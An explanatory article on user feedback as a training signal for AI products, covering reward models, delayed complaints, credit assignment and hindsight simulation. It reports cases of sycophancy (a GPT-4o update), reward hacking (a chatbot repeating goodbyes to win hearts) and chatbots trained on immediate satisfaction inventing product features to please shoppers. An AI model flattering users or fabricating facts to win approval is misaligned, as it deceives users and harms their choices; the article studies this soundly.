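# The quality of user feedback as a training signal in AI products

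## User feedback and how it trains an AI system

User feedback is anything users say or do about a system's output that a developer records and can use to judge or train the system. Examples include a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer and the keystroke a programmer uses to accept a suggested line of code. Many AI products collect feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the feedback forms of 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search.

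Developers collect user feedback because users ask real questions, in greater numbers and variety than a test team could invent, and rate the answers for free. But a system trained on feedback learns whatever the feedback rewards, which can differ from what helps users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably helped make an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

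### Signals from users

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from behaviour, such as a programmer keeping a suggestion, a reader copying a paragraph from an answer, or a dissatisfied user asking for the answer again or closing the tab.

The user's next message often contains a judgement too. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort critical messages into four kinds: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, or asks for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, class such messages as implicit feedback, because someone who types "no, wrong year" wants a better answer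 and isn't trying to report to the developer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, use the term more broadly and call a heart emoji implicit, although the user has to press and hold on the answer to leave one. By the definition above, the emoji is explicit feedback.

Implicit feedback is attractive because it is plentiful. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button at 1 to 3 per cent, whereas almost all users scroll, copy or retype. But this behaviour is hard to interpret. Google PAIR's guide for product designers, *Feedback + Control*, points out that a person who interacts with an item may be trying to dismiss it, or may be only briefly curious.

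Product users also differ from paid annotators, the other main source of human judgements. An annotator typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, following detailed written guidelines on priorities and corner cases. A user sees one answer to their own question and has no guidelines and no obligation to the developer. The annotator's verdict is therefore easier to control and interpret, but the user knows what they wanted and may later find out whether the answer worked. Many developers use both sources. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes building chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, relies mainly on trained annotators and gives user signals a secondary place because they stay noisy even after heavy filtering.

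### From a reaction to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a wine stain out of a wool jumper. The chatbot warmly and confidently recommends a hot wash, which can shrink wool. The user reacts with a heart before trying it. The system that Han and colleagues built for Meta's chatbot shows how a reaction like this can be used to train an AI system.

The product first logs the reaction along with the answer and the conversation that led up to it. It then labels the answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. About one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a 0 means very little. The user may have disliked the answer, liked it and moved on, or never known the button existed. To offset the rarity of hearts, Han and colleagues assembled a million labelled examples, a tenth of which had received one.

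The developer uses these examples to train a reward model, which predicts the feedback an output would receive. Given a conversation and an answer, it outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the user would leave a heart. Training penalises bad estimates by −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0, so an estimate of 0.9 for the hot-wash answer incurs a penalty of 0.11 if the user left a heart and 2.30 if not. Repeating this over a million examples adjusts the reward model until it can score answers that no user has seen, and each user's reaction has a small effect on those scores.

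The last training step is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher reward more likely and outputs with lower reward less likely. The chatbot being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an output in each situation. At Meta, the policy wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta used the best one to update the policy. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety, and a penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. If warm answers collected more hearts than cool ones, the policy becomes warmer, even on questions unrelated to wool.

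Some products skip the reward model and turn behaviour straight into reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how this works for Cursor, a code editor that proposes the programmer's next edit. Say a suggestion is worth showing if the programmer would accept it at least one time in four. The developer can then assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

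0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25 per cent. The policy that collects the most reward therefore shows those suggestions and no others. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

This direct method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained, because it estimates how reward would change if that version changed slightly. After each update, the existing data come from an outdated version, so Cursor releases new versions to users throughout the day. A reward model partly avoids this problem because it can score new outputs immediately, but its scores still depend on how people reacted to older outputs.

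Before releasing the new model, the developer usually runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the new model. Nie and colleagues typically give each version 10 per cent of traffic and compare them over a week.

The label from that one heart can do other work along the way:

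- It can help to choose training examples. In rejection sampling, the developer has a model write several answers to a real prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one if its score clears a threshold, and trains the next version to imitate it.
- It can help to decide on a release. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates in its A/B tests, and Han and colleagues propose holding back any candidate model whose predicted rate of hearts falls.
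- It can help to find faults. Staff read what users send in, look for recurring themes and change the product by hand.

Some of these uses are riskier than others. A person reading complaints can notice a rating that makes no sense and set it aside, but an optimisation algorithm cannot. When developers use the same signal to train a model and to decide whether to release it, the release test repeats any mistake the signal introduced in training.

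### What developers want and what they record

Developers want to raise the benefit to the user (V), but they can observe only the recorded feedback (F), so they train the system to raise F. In the jumper example, F is 1, but V is negative because hot water shrinks wool, and no log records the state of the jumper.

User feedback is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the developer wants. Every proxy contains errors. Across millions of users, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors do not.

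Imagine two ways of answering a question, one candid and one flattering. The candid answer helps 60 per cent of users and the flattering one 50 per cent. Let a be the chance that a user whom the answer failed still clicks thumbs-up, and d the chance that a user whom it helped clicks thumbs-down. If everyone rates, the expected share of thumbs-up is

F = a + (1 − a − d)V.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use the same formula for errors in the software that marks AI answers in mathematics and coding. If one rating in five flips at random, whichever answer it concerns, a and d are both 0.2, and the candid answer scores 56 per cent and the flattering one 50. The gap narrows from ten points to six, but the candid answer still ranks higher, and the developer can compensate by collecting about 2.8 times as many ratings. If instead the only error is that 30 per cent of the users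 whom the flattering answer failed approve of it anyway, the flattering answer scores 65 per cent and the candid one 60.

| Error in the ratings | Thumbs-up, candid | Thumbs-up, flattering | Risk of ranking them wrongly, 100 ratings each | Risk with 10,000 ratings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 8% | about 0 |
| Random | 56% | 50% | 20% | about 0 |
| Systematic | 60% | 65% | 77% | about 100% |

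As a developer collects more ratings, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, but any systematic error stays the same size. With 100 ratings, random error might still lead the developer to the right answer despite the systematic error, but with 10,000 it will not.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging and can make training stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start. User feedback is messier than the output of automatic checkers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model absorbs a consistent slant in human annotators' judgements, and that enlarging the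 dataset does not reliably remove it.

Unlike measurement, training searches for outputs with high F, and those where F overstates V are among the easiest to find. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Meta's chatbot provides a harmless example. Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version trained most heavily on hearts, hearts rose by 28 per cent, but the share of responses containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing.

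A flawed proxy can still be useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes a typical course of training in which real quality improves with the measured reward for a while, then peaks and declines as the reward keeps rising. How soon the two diverge depends on how closely F follows V to begin with.

### Four properties of feedback

Four questions about the feedback help distinguish the ways F can fail to follow V: when it arrives, whether it accurately reflects users' experience, how much information it carries, and whether it will last. These questions are only a way to organize the subject, and a single defect often falls under more than one.

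Feedback is timely if it comes late enough for the user to know the outcome and early enough to train on. A user who gives a heart to an answer recommending a hot wash before washing the jumper doesn't yet know whether the advice was good. Training on feedback that comes too early teaches a system to write answers that look right on first reading. When feedback comes too late, the system learns to correct a version of itself that users no longer see.

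Feedback is honest if the record as a whole reflects users' real experience without systematic distortion, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Suppose polite users leave hearts for laundry advice they never follow, while users whose jumpers shrank after following it leave no feedback. The record is then false, even though nobody lied, and a system trained on it learns to please the users who click, whatever their reasons.

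A heart marks the entire answer as good without distinguishing the friendly tone from the washing temperature. Such feedback lacks sufficiency, meaning enough information to show what was right or wrong and what to change. Without that information, the system learns to repeat features that only happened to accompany approval, as with the chatbot's goodbyes.

Sustainability is whether users can and will keep giving feedback of the same quality over time. A chatbot that asked for a rating after every answer would collect many ratings at first, but later many users would ignore the request and others would click anything to dismiss it. A system still training on those ratings would learn from the preferences of the few users who still answered thoughtfully, mixed with careless clicks, as if together they represented all users.

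## Feedback that arrives late

Some reactions take days. A user who gets bad laundry advice on Monday may not wash the jumper and complain until Saturday. If the developer trains the model on Wednesday, the log contains no complaint, just as it would if the advice had been good. A developer who counts every missing complaint as a satisfied user then trains the model to repeat the mistake. The "no complaint" label is a false negative because the complaint comes later. Statisticians call the outcome censored, because observation stopped before it happened.

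Online advertisers ran into this problem years before chatbot developers did, and most of the remedies come from them. They want to predict the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Gao and Yang (2022), in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, analysed logs from the advertising company Criteo, counting purchases up to a month after the click. About 64 per cent of those purchases came on the first day and 13 per cent after the twelfth. A complaint about an AI answer also takes time to arrive, if it comes at all.

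### What a missing complaint means

Suppose that 10 per cent of a chatbot's answers eventually draw a complaint, and that the delay before each complaint follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two days. A complaint that is still to come then has the same chance of arriving in the next hour, however old the answer is. When the answers are t days old, a share 1 − e^(−t/2) of their complaints has arrived.

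Of 1,000 such answers, 100 will eventually draw a complaint. Only 39 of those complaints will have arrived after one day, so the measured rate will be 3.9 per cent. Of the 961 answers without a complaint by then, 61 (6.3 per cent) will still get one.

| Age of the answers | Complaints that have arrived | Measured complaint rate | Chance that an answer without a complaint still gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
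| 5 hours | 10% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1 day | 39% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 2 days | 63% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 7 days | 97% | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| 14 days | 99.9% | 10.0% | 0.01% |

Now suppose the developer releases a worse version, with 15 per cent of its answers eventually drawing a complaint. After a day, 5.9 per cent of its oldest answers have drawn one. Most of its answers are newer, and if users asked their questions evenly through the day, the rate across all of them is only 3.2 per cent. The old version's answers have had weeks to collect complaints and show the full 10 per cent. A dashboard would therefore show the new version with about a third of the old version's complaint rate, even though its eventual rate is 50 per cent higher.

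An A/B test largely prevents this because both versions answer questions over the same period, so their answers are equally old. When the answers are one day old, the figures are 5.9 per cent and 3.9 per cent. The gap will grow, but the versions are already ranked correctly.

The order can still come out wrong if the two versions fail at different speeds. Say the new version makes subtler mistakes, which users take six days on average to notice instead of two. Its measured rate after one day is 2.3 per cent, against 3.9 for the old version, and it goes on looking better until the answers are six days old. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, write the measured rate as a product:

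rate measured by age a = eventual rate × share of events that arrive by age a.

An early complaint count is the eventual number of complaints multiplied by the share that has arrived so far. A low count can mean that few people will complain or that complaints are arriving slowly, and the developer needs separate evidence on delays to tell which.

Experiments that shift traffic towards the leading version while they run are more vulnerable to late feedback, because an early false lead changes which version the next users see. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, devised two algorithms for this situation that assume the developer already knows the distribution of delays. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) drops that assumption and estimates the eventual outcome and the delay together during the experiment.

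### Complete labels or fresh data

The simplest remedy is to wait a fixed time before training on an answer. In the example, a developer who waits at least two weeks has almost no false negatives. But in a product that changes weekly, answers that old are no longer on-policy data. A developer who retrains every five hours, as Cursor does, would see a tenth of the complaints in the example before the next update.

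Gao and Yang measured how much waiting for labels worsens a model's predictions. They scored predictions by relative cross-entropy, the percentage by which a model's penalty falls below that of always guessing the average rate. A model that waited the full 30 days for its labels scored 13.0. An "oracle" model, trained on equally complete data with no delay, scored 15.8. Nobody can build the oracle in practice, since it uses purchases that haven't happened yet, but the 2.8-point gap is the most that any remedy could recover.

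Shorter windows keep training data fresher but label more late reactions as negatives. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, predicted clicks on Twitter's video ads, which can come minutes or hours after the ad appears. A model that waited one hour before labelling an ad scored 8.0, and one that waited nine hours scored 11.2, where higher is better. The false negatives in the one-hour labels evidently did more harm than the extra eight-hour delay, although the test labels also used a nine-hour window, which favours the second model. They also report, without giving figures, that delaying model updates by even five minutes could be very damaging at Twitter. The right window depends on how fast reactions arrive compared with how fast the product and its users change, so a window that suits one product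 is a poor guide for another.

### Modelling the delay

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) presents a way to use recent data without treating them as complete. Conversions in that work arrived up to a month after the ad. The method fits two models at once. One predicts p, the probability that the event ever happens. The other predicts the delay before it happens, using an exponential distribution with rate λ and mean 1/λ. Both p and λ can vary with what the developer knows about the case, such as the type of question or the user's device.

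Every case in the log is in one of two states. If a complaint has arrived after a delay d, two things happened: the answer was one that draws a complaint, and the complaint took time d. The probability density for this is

p × λe^(−λd).

If no complaint has arrived by age a, there are two possible explanations. Either none will ever come, with probability 1 − p, or one will come but takes longer than a, with probability p × e^(−λa). The total is

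1 − p + p e^(−λa).

The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of these terms over all cases, in the form that Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out:

ln L = Σ (complaint seen) [ln p + ln λ − λd] + Σ (none yet) ln[1 − p + p e^(−λa)].

Training finds the p and λ that maximise this sum. For a brand-new answer, a is 0, the last term is ln 1 = 0, and the missing complaint has no effect on p. For a very old answer, e^(−λa) is close to 0 and the term becomes ln(1 − p), the usual penalty for a confirmed "no". For answers in between, the missing complaint counts in part. With the numbers above, a day without a complaint lowers the estimate of p a little more than a third as strongly as two weeks without one. The chance that an answer without a complaint will still get one is p e^(−λa) divided by the whole of the second expression, which gives the 6.3 per cent.

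A single day of data can help predict complaints that take a week to arrive, because it shows how quickly complaints thin out. If the mean delay is two days, complaints about a batch of answers arrive at 61 per cent of the initial rate by the end of the first day. If the rate had hardly dropped, the model would estimate long delays and many complaints still to come.

That inference depends on the assumed shape of the delay curve. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that real delays in advertising are long-tailed, differ between advertisers, change over time and often fit no standard distribution. Delays in complaints about AI answers are probably at least as irregular. A user finds out within a minute that a line of code doesn't run, but may not find out for months that tax advice was wrong.

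The method is also slow to fit, because the likelihood can have several peaks. Safari and colleagues proposed a faster one, which first fits an ordinary model that treats every missing event as a "no". That makes the estimates too low, so the method then corrects them for the share of events that should have arrived by now. For a single group of day-old answers, this means dividing 3.9 per cent by 0.39, which recovers the original 10 per cent.

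Chapelle also assumes that an event, once observed, is never reversed. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies purchases on the shopping app Taobao, where customers can return items for a refund. The measured success rate is too low when some purchases are still to come, and too high when some refunds are. A model that predicted kept purchases directly overestimated their number by 24 per cent. Predicting purchases and refunds separately and then combining the two predictions cut the overestimate to 4 per cent. Feedback on a code suggestion can be reversed in the same way, when a programmer accepts the suggestion and deletes it the next day.

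### Counting now and correcting later

Chapelle's method requires the developer to store snapshots of old cases and revisit them as they age, which takes a lot of resources in a system that trains continuously. Ktena and colleagues wanted to keep Twitter's existing pipeline, which recorded every ad as a "no" the moment it appeared and added a second copy labeled "yes" if a click followed.

In the complaint example, this pipeline produces 1,000 noes immediately and 100 yeses over the following days. A model trained on all 1,100 records learns a complaint rate of 9.1 per cent instead of 10. The error grows with the true rate, and an event that happens half the time would appear to happen a third of the time.

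Importance weights correct this by making some records count more than others, so that the biased data behave on average like unbiased data. Each "yes" keeps a weight of 1 and each "no" gets a weight of 1 − p. If p is 10 per cent, the 1,000 noes count as 900 and the 100 yeses still count as 100, which gives the correct rate of 10 per cent. (The main derivation by Ktena and colleagues also multiplies both weights by 1 + p, which leaves their ratio unchanged.) Since nobody knows p in advance, the model uses its own current estimate. Ktena and colleagues show that training still pushes the estimate towards the true value.

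In a week-long live test at Twitter, the weighted model raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55 per cent and the rate of paid clicks by 23 per cent. These are big gains, but the baseline model made no correction for false negatives, and the test ignored advertisers' budgets. Offline, the weighted method with no waiting scored 11.5, against 11.2 for the nine-hour window. Waiting nine hours therefore achieved most of the weighted method's gain over the one-hour window.

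The weights cancel the duplicate records but don't account for complaints that haven't arrived yet. One day after a new version has given 1,000 answers, the data contain 1,000 records marked "no complaint" and 39 marked "complaint". The corrected estimate is then 3.9 per cent, with no allowance for complaints still to come. In a steady stream this hardly matters, because late complaints about last week's answers make up for those still missing about today's. After a release they don't, so the new version again looks better than it is. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the "no complaint" records reach the model before the complaints that should offset them, and suggest time-dependent weights as future work.

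Gao and Yang also object that a model that weights its training data by its own predictions can feed its errors back into its training. When they tested a 2021 successor to the Twitter method, its score ranged from 13.4 to 14.3 across runs with the same settings. The other methods' scores varied by about 0.01.

### A separate model for each window

Gao and Yang's method splits the waiting period. They trained five models on the Criteo logs, for purchases on day 1, day 2, days 3 to 5, days 6 to 12 and days 13 to 31. Each model waits only for its own window to close, so none of them trains on false negatives. The model for day 1 is nearly up to date, while the one for days 13 to 31 is a month behind. The predicted conversion rate is the sum of the five predictions. This method scored 14.7, about 60 per cent of the way from the 30-day wait's score to the oracle's.

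For the chatbot, three windows might cover the first day, days 2 and 3, and days 4 to 14. For the old version, they contribute 3.9, 3.8 and 2.2 percentage points, which add up to 10 after rounding. Once the first window's model has adjusted to the worse new version, it predicts 5.9 points, while the other two models still reflect the old version. The total is then 12.0 per cent, which is below the true 15 but above 10, so the developer sees the decline within about a day. If the new version's mistakes take six days to surface, however, the total is 8.4 per cent and the method still ranks the versions wrongly.

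Gao and Yang also had trouble with old data in the later windows. When they predicted the value of purchases, their method had the smallest squared error of any practical method, but its average bias was 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the oracle. They traced most of the bias to the later windows. Narrower windows would give fresher labels but leave fewer events in each to learn from, so Gao and Yang recommend windows with roughly equal numbers of events.

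Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, refined the method in November 2026. Each of their models predicts the chance of an event in its window given that none has come before, and trains only on cases that reached that window without one. In the chatbot example these chances are 3.9, 4.0 and 2.4 per cent. An answer that has passed its first day without a complaint has a remaining risk of

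1 − (1 − 0.040)(1 − 0.024) = 6.3 per cent,

the same figure as from Chapelle's model, but without any assumption that delays are exponential. To offset the shortage of events in each window, Tejera Vicente and colleagues train the same network to predict a more common signal of engagement as well. That could matter for chatbots, where explicit feedback is rare to begin with.

In July 2026, Li and colleagues returned to Chapelle's split between whether a purchase will come and when. They trained the model of whether a purchase will come on clicks that were an hour old, and the model of delays on purchases as they arrived, however old the click. The delay model needs a correction because the purchases arriving today come from clicks on both busy and quiet days. If a chatbot's traffic doubled this week, recent answers would supply an unusually large share of today's complaints, and complaints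 would seem to come faster than they do. Li and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many purchases each past period's clicks should eventually produce.

Li and colleagues also compared methods from 2014 to 2026 on the same data, measuring how much of the gap between hour-old labels and perfect labels each one closed. Measured by prediction penalty, Chapelle's method closed 24 per cent of the gap on Criteo's logs and 5 per cent on a larger industrial dataset. The best of the other earlier methods closed about 70 per cent on each dataset, and their own method closed 90 per cent. In an eight-day A/B test on the video app Kwai, their method raised conversions by 2.1 per cent. Although they had trained with the best available correction, they still waited until 30 days had passed since every click in the test, so that they could judge the outcome on complete labels. An AI developer can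 do the same when a release decision allows the time.

### Which turn does a late reaction concern?

When a complaint arrives late, the developer has to work out which answers caused it. An advertiser can match a purchase to a click, but a conversation may contain twenty answers, and the user may have followed several of them. In reinforcement learning, deciding how to divide a reward or penalty among the actions that led to it is called the credit assignment problem.

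*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) is an early description of the problem for human feedback. In its framework, TAMER, a person watches a software agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts. People need a moment to react, and by then the agent has moved on to other actions. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over the agent's recent actions, weighting each action by how likely it is, given the delay, that the person was reacting to it. Suppose people take between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely, and the agent acts every 0.2 seconds. The latest action then gets no credit, and the two before it get half each. Like Chapelle, Knox and Stone use a distribution of delays, but to identify the action that prompted a reaction rather than to judge whether a reaction is still coming.

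Knox, Stone and Breazeal later spelled out the assumptions behind TAMER. The trainer already considers long-term consequences when judging an action, and the only delay is the time it takes to form and send the judgement. Neither assumption holds for a user who complains on Saturday about Monday's advice on washing a jumper. The user learned the consequences only by washing it, and when the complaint arrives five days later, its timing can't show which of several answers given a minute apart caused the problem.

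One fallback is to penalise the whole conversation. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well chatbots manage users' emotions, identifies the weakness: a single reward at the end cannot show which turn helped or hurt. A common refinement is to pass the final reward back through the conversation, shrinking it at each step. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support dialogue, gives the standard formula for the return at turn t,

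R(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each turn and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast credit fades. Suppose the chatbot asked about the fabric, recommended the hot wash, suggested drying the jumper flat and wished the user luck. If a complaint counts as a reward of −1 on the last turn and γ is 0.9, the goodbye takes the most blame.

| Chatbot's turn | Return, γ = 0.9 | Estimated chance of a good outcome after the turn | Credit from the change |
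|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the fabric | −0.73 | 70% | +0.10 |
| Recommends a hot wash | −0.81 | 20% | −0.50 |
| Suggests drying flat | −0.90 | 20% | 0 |
| Wishes the user luck | −1.00 | 20% | 0 |

Misplaced blame partly averages out over many conversations, because goodbyes follow good advice as well as bad. But this takes many late complaints, which are scarce. *MICA* speeds up the process by sampling several conversations from the same opening and comparing them turn by turn. This requires simulated users, because a developer can't return a real user to the start of a conversation.

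The last two columns of the table show another approach. After each turn, a model estimates the chance that the conversation will end well, here starting from 60 per cent, and each turn gets credit for the change it made. Nearly all the blame now falls on the hot wash. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) uses a language model to give this kind of turn-by-turn feedback, and contrasts it with feedback on the finished dialogue, which reduces everything to one outcome. *TRACE* (2026), which assigns credit to single turns without training a separate model to estimate progress, cites work from 1999 showing that rewards based on changes in such estimates can leave the underlying goal unchanged.

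But the estimates have to be good. A model that hasn't learned that hot water shrinks wool wouldn't lower its estimate after the second turn, and one trained on hearts might raise it because the answer was warm and confident. To learn that hot washes end badly, a model needs the late complaints, which bring the problems of missing labels described above.

Feedback is easier to match to the turn that caused it when it arrives within the same conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) groups everything an agent does between two user messages, including its calls to other software, and treats the user's next message as evidence about that group. *EIBench* takes its turn-by-turn rewards from changes in a simulated user's emotional state. Both rely on simulated users, who react at once. A real user may come back later and open a new conversation, where the preceding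 turns have nothing to do with the advice they are reacting to. The best clue then is what the user writes. A message like "The hot wash you suggested ruined my jumper" identifies the turn regardless of the delay, which a thumbs-down on the new conversation can't do.

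## Feedback given before the user knows the outcome

A developer who waits long enough will eventually see a late complaint, but waiting doesn't correct a rating that was given too early. If a user hearts advice on washing a jumper before trying it, the log is already complete, but the heart records only the user's prediction that the advice would work. Unless the user comes back to change the rating, that prediction stays in the training data as if it were a result. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces the problem to the standard way of training on human preferences, in which people judge answers on the spot.

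### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, judge a conversation by what happens to the user after it. If the conversation ends at time k and its consequences play out over the next N steps, the user's utility is

U = Σ γ^t r(t), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where r(t) measures how well things go for the user at step t, and γ again makes later steps count for less.

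The foresight value is the utility the user expects at the end of the conversation, based on their beliefs at that point. The hindsight value is the expected utility calculated using a world model, which is software that predicts the consequences of the user's actions. The developer can exclude the conversation from the world model's input so that the chatbot's messages don't affect the prediction.

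Suppose soaking the jumper in cold water removes the stain six times in ten, and count a clean jumper as 1 and a stained one as 0. If the chatbot mentions these odds, the user expects 0.6. If it leaves them out, the user might expect 0.9, although the jumper still comes clean only six times in ten. A developer who rewards the foresight value therefore gives the chatbot an extra 0.3 for leaving out the odds. To gain the same 0.3 honestly, the chatbot would need a method that works nine times in ten, and such a method may not exist.

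### Advice on shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested this in three tasks, in which a chatbot helps a customer choose a restaurant, an online course or a product from an online shop. Each task has ten categories, such as televisions or Japanese restaurants, and every case offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the whole list. The customer needs one particular feature and has to ask the chatbot which options have it. Some entries are marked "not specified", so the chatbot could make something up.

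The customer then picks an option or leaves. The true utility of that choice is:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature;
- the lowest price of any option with the feature, divided by the price paid, if the purchase has it.

In one case, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify a resolution. Buying C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if an unspecified resolution counts as a failure. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K and was the cheapest option, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes correctly recommended C.

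When the conversation ends, both customers expect an 8K television, but the one who chose B expects to pay $428 less. Anyone comparing the two services at that moment would probably prefer the chatbot that gave the false answer.

Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the customer, because collecting real outcomes would have meant letting thousands of people make bad purchases. The model simulated the outcome and compared the service from two shops. Under immediate feedback, it made the comparison straight after the conversations. Under "partial hindsight", they first told it whether its purchase had the required feature, and under "oracle hindsight" they gave it full information about the outcome. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training a smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. They trained the chatbots with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm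 that used a reward model here, and with DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly.

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. These are the final scores for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
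| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers made such a purchase and would have done better to buy nothing. PPO did more damage than DPO, probably because it keeps generating new answers during training and so finds more answers that the judge rates highly. Satisfaction is lower with hindsight partly because a truthful chatbot sometimes has to tell customers that nothing in the shop suits them.

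Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks. After training on immediate feedback from the shopping task alone, its accuracy on a separate test of recognising made-up answers fell from 57 to 50 per cent. After training on simulated outcomes instead, its accuracy was 58 per cent.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, 100 with each. Participants rated the service out of five after making their choice. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the service again. Finally, buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

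| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test comparing ratings at the end of the conversation would have found no meaningful difference between them, even though most customers regretted their purchases with only one of them. These first ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but showed no significant correlation for the other.

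The participants shopped for products to meet requirements that the researchers had assigned, and they learned the outcome within a session of about five minutes. Real users would have more at stake, but might have forgotten much of the conversation by the time they could judge the advice.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator will sometimes predict the wrong outcome, but Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes still help because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. In the television case, suppose the simulator gets the resolution wrong one time in five, and the judge gives 1 for a television with 8K and −1 for one without. Recommending C scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and recommending B scores −0.6. For an error rate e, the scores are 1 − 2e and −(1 − 2e), so the truthful answer scores higher as long as the simulator is right more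 than half the time.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with Llama-2-7B, the same model as the chatbot. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. The small simulator therefore kept 93 per cent of the large one's improvement over immediate feedback. However, this outcome was easy to simulate because the product list largely determines whether a television has 8K. Predicting whether a jumper will survive a particular wash is much harder.

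The argument also covers only what the chatbot says about an option, not which option it chooses to recommend. If a simulator wrongly treats hot water as safe for wool, every simulated hot wash ends well, and training makes the chatbot recommend hot washes more often. Enough training on simulated outcomes will tend to steer the chatbot toward options whose results the simulator overestimates.

Partial hindsight also leaves out the options that the customer didn't buy. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which option A had for $950 and option B for $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A qualified, and the customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950 = 0.81. The simulated outcome confirmed that A's racks were adjustable but couldn't show that the cheaper machine had them too, so the judge had no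 basis for penalising the mistake.

A simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps distorts the comparison between two answers by at most an amount proportional to γ^(N+1), so each extra step lowers this limit by a factor of γ. However, a simulation that stops before the jumper goes into the machine can still miss the consequences that matter.

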